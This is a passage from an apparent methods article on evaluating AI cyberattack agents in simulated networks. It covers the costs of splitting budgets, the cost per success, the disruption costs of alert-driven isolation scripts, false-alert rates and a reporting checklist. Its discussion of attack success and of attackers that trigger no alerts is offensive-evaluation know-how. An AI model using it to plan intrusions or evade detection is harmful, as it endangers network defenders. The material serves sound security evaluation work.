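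Splitting a fixed budget between agents is different from giving each one a full budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared one long attempt with ten attempts a tenth as long. The short attempts raised the success rate from 50% to 78% on medical questions, but only from 66% to 72% on step-by-step computer tasks. The researchers didn't make this comparison for cyber tasks, but an intrusion is more like the computer tasks, so splitting the budget would probably help less than it did on medical questions.

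Reports need to give elapsed time, tokens and the number of agents together, because an attacker can often save time by using more tokens or agents. Irregular proposed a measure that helps to combine them, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 a run, the fast attacker's 30% pass rate under the alert-triggered rule means each success costs about $33, which is cheap for an attacker who can keep trying new targets.

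### Ordinary users and the cost of false alarms

The range also needs harmless activity and a score for disruption, or a script that isolates every machine in the first minute will look like an excellent defender. Nyberg and colleagues included both. Simulated employees exchanged emails, opened files and used internal websites, while a simulated administrator sometimes logged in to other machines remotely. The researchers scored each defender by adding the cost of the machines the attacker had compromised to the cost of the machines the defender had shut down or cut off from other parts of the network. One defender was a simple script that acted on every alert it could link to a possible attack. Against an attacker that took a direct route, with simulated users present, the average costs were:

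| Defender | Cost of the attack | Cost of disruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Script that acts on every alert | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| People with experience of reading logs | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |

The script roughly halved the damage from the attack, but its total cost was more than three times that of doing nothing. Ordinary activity by simulated users more than doubled the script's disruption cost, which was 3,790 without them. Against an attacker that explored the network more widely, the cost was 10,875 for doing nothing, 12,157 for the script and 2,875 for the people. Only five people took part, three against the direct attacker and two against the other.

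The totals depend on how heavily the researchers weighted lost availability. A hospital might give it even more weight, while a company guarding trade secrets might prefer the script. Testers should therefore report the harm from the attack and the harm from disruption separately, so readers can apply their own weights.

Runs with no attacker are the simplest way to measure false alerts, because every alert in them is false. Nyberg and colleagues checked for alerts every 30 seconds. In runs without an attacker, the average chance of a false alert at each check was 1.7% for each attack step they tracked, and 3.3% when the runs included simulated users. At 3.3%, a two-hour run would produce about eight false alerts per attack step.

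Such runs also show the highest pass rate that an attacker who triggers no alerts could reach. If false alarms cause the script to isolate the laptop within three hours in 20% of these runs, a three-hour attack can pass at most 80% of the time, and a measured pass rate of 79% would be close to the best possible.

Harmless activity should follow the same schedule in every run, so that no attacker faces a busier network than another. *ACTING* (2026) describes a platform for linking cyber ranges, with a user simulator that follows a timeline of actions set before the exercise. Trainers can change the timeline during an exercise, which is useful for teaching but would make a test harder to repeat.

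### What a report needs to state

For readers to interpret a result, the report needs to state:

- the goal, the attacker's starting access, and the event that starts the clock;
- the deadline, the alerts that count, the response delay, and the real defender these settings represent;
- which machines the script isolates or reimages, whether the attacker can continue afterwards, and which credentials and notes it keeps;
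- the EDR product's version and settings, and anything it blocked without the script;
- the exact wording of what the attacker was told about the defender;
- the number of passes and runs under each condition, with intervals, and the completion time and first alert time of every run;
- the elapsed time, tokens and number of agents in each run, and which limit ended it;
- the harmless activity on the network, and how often the script isolated or reimaged machines when there was no attacker.
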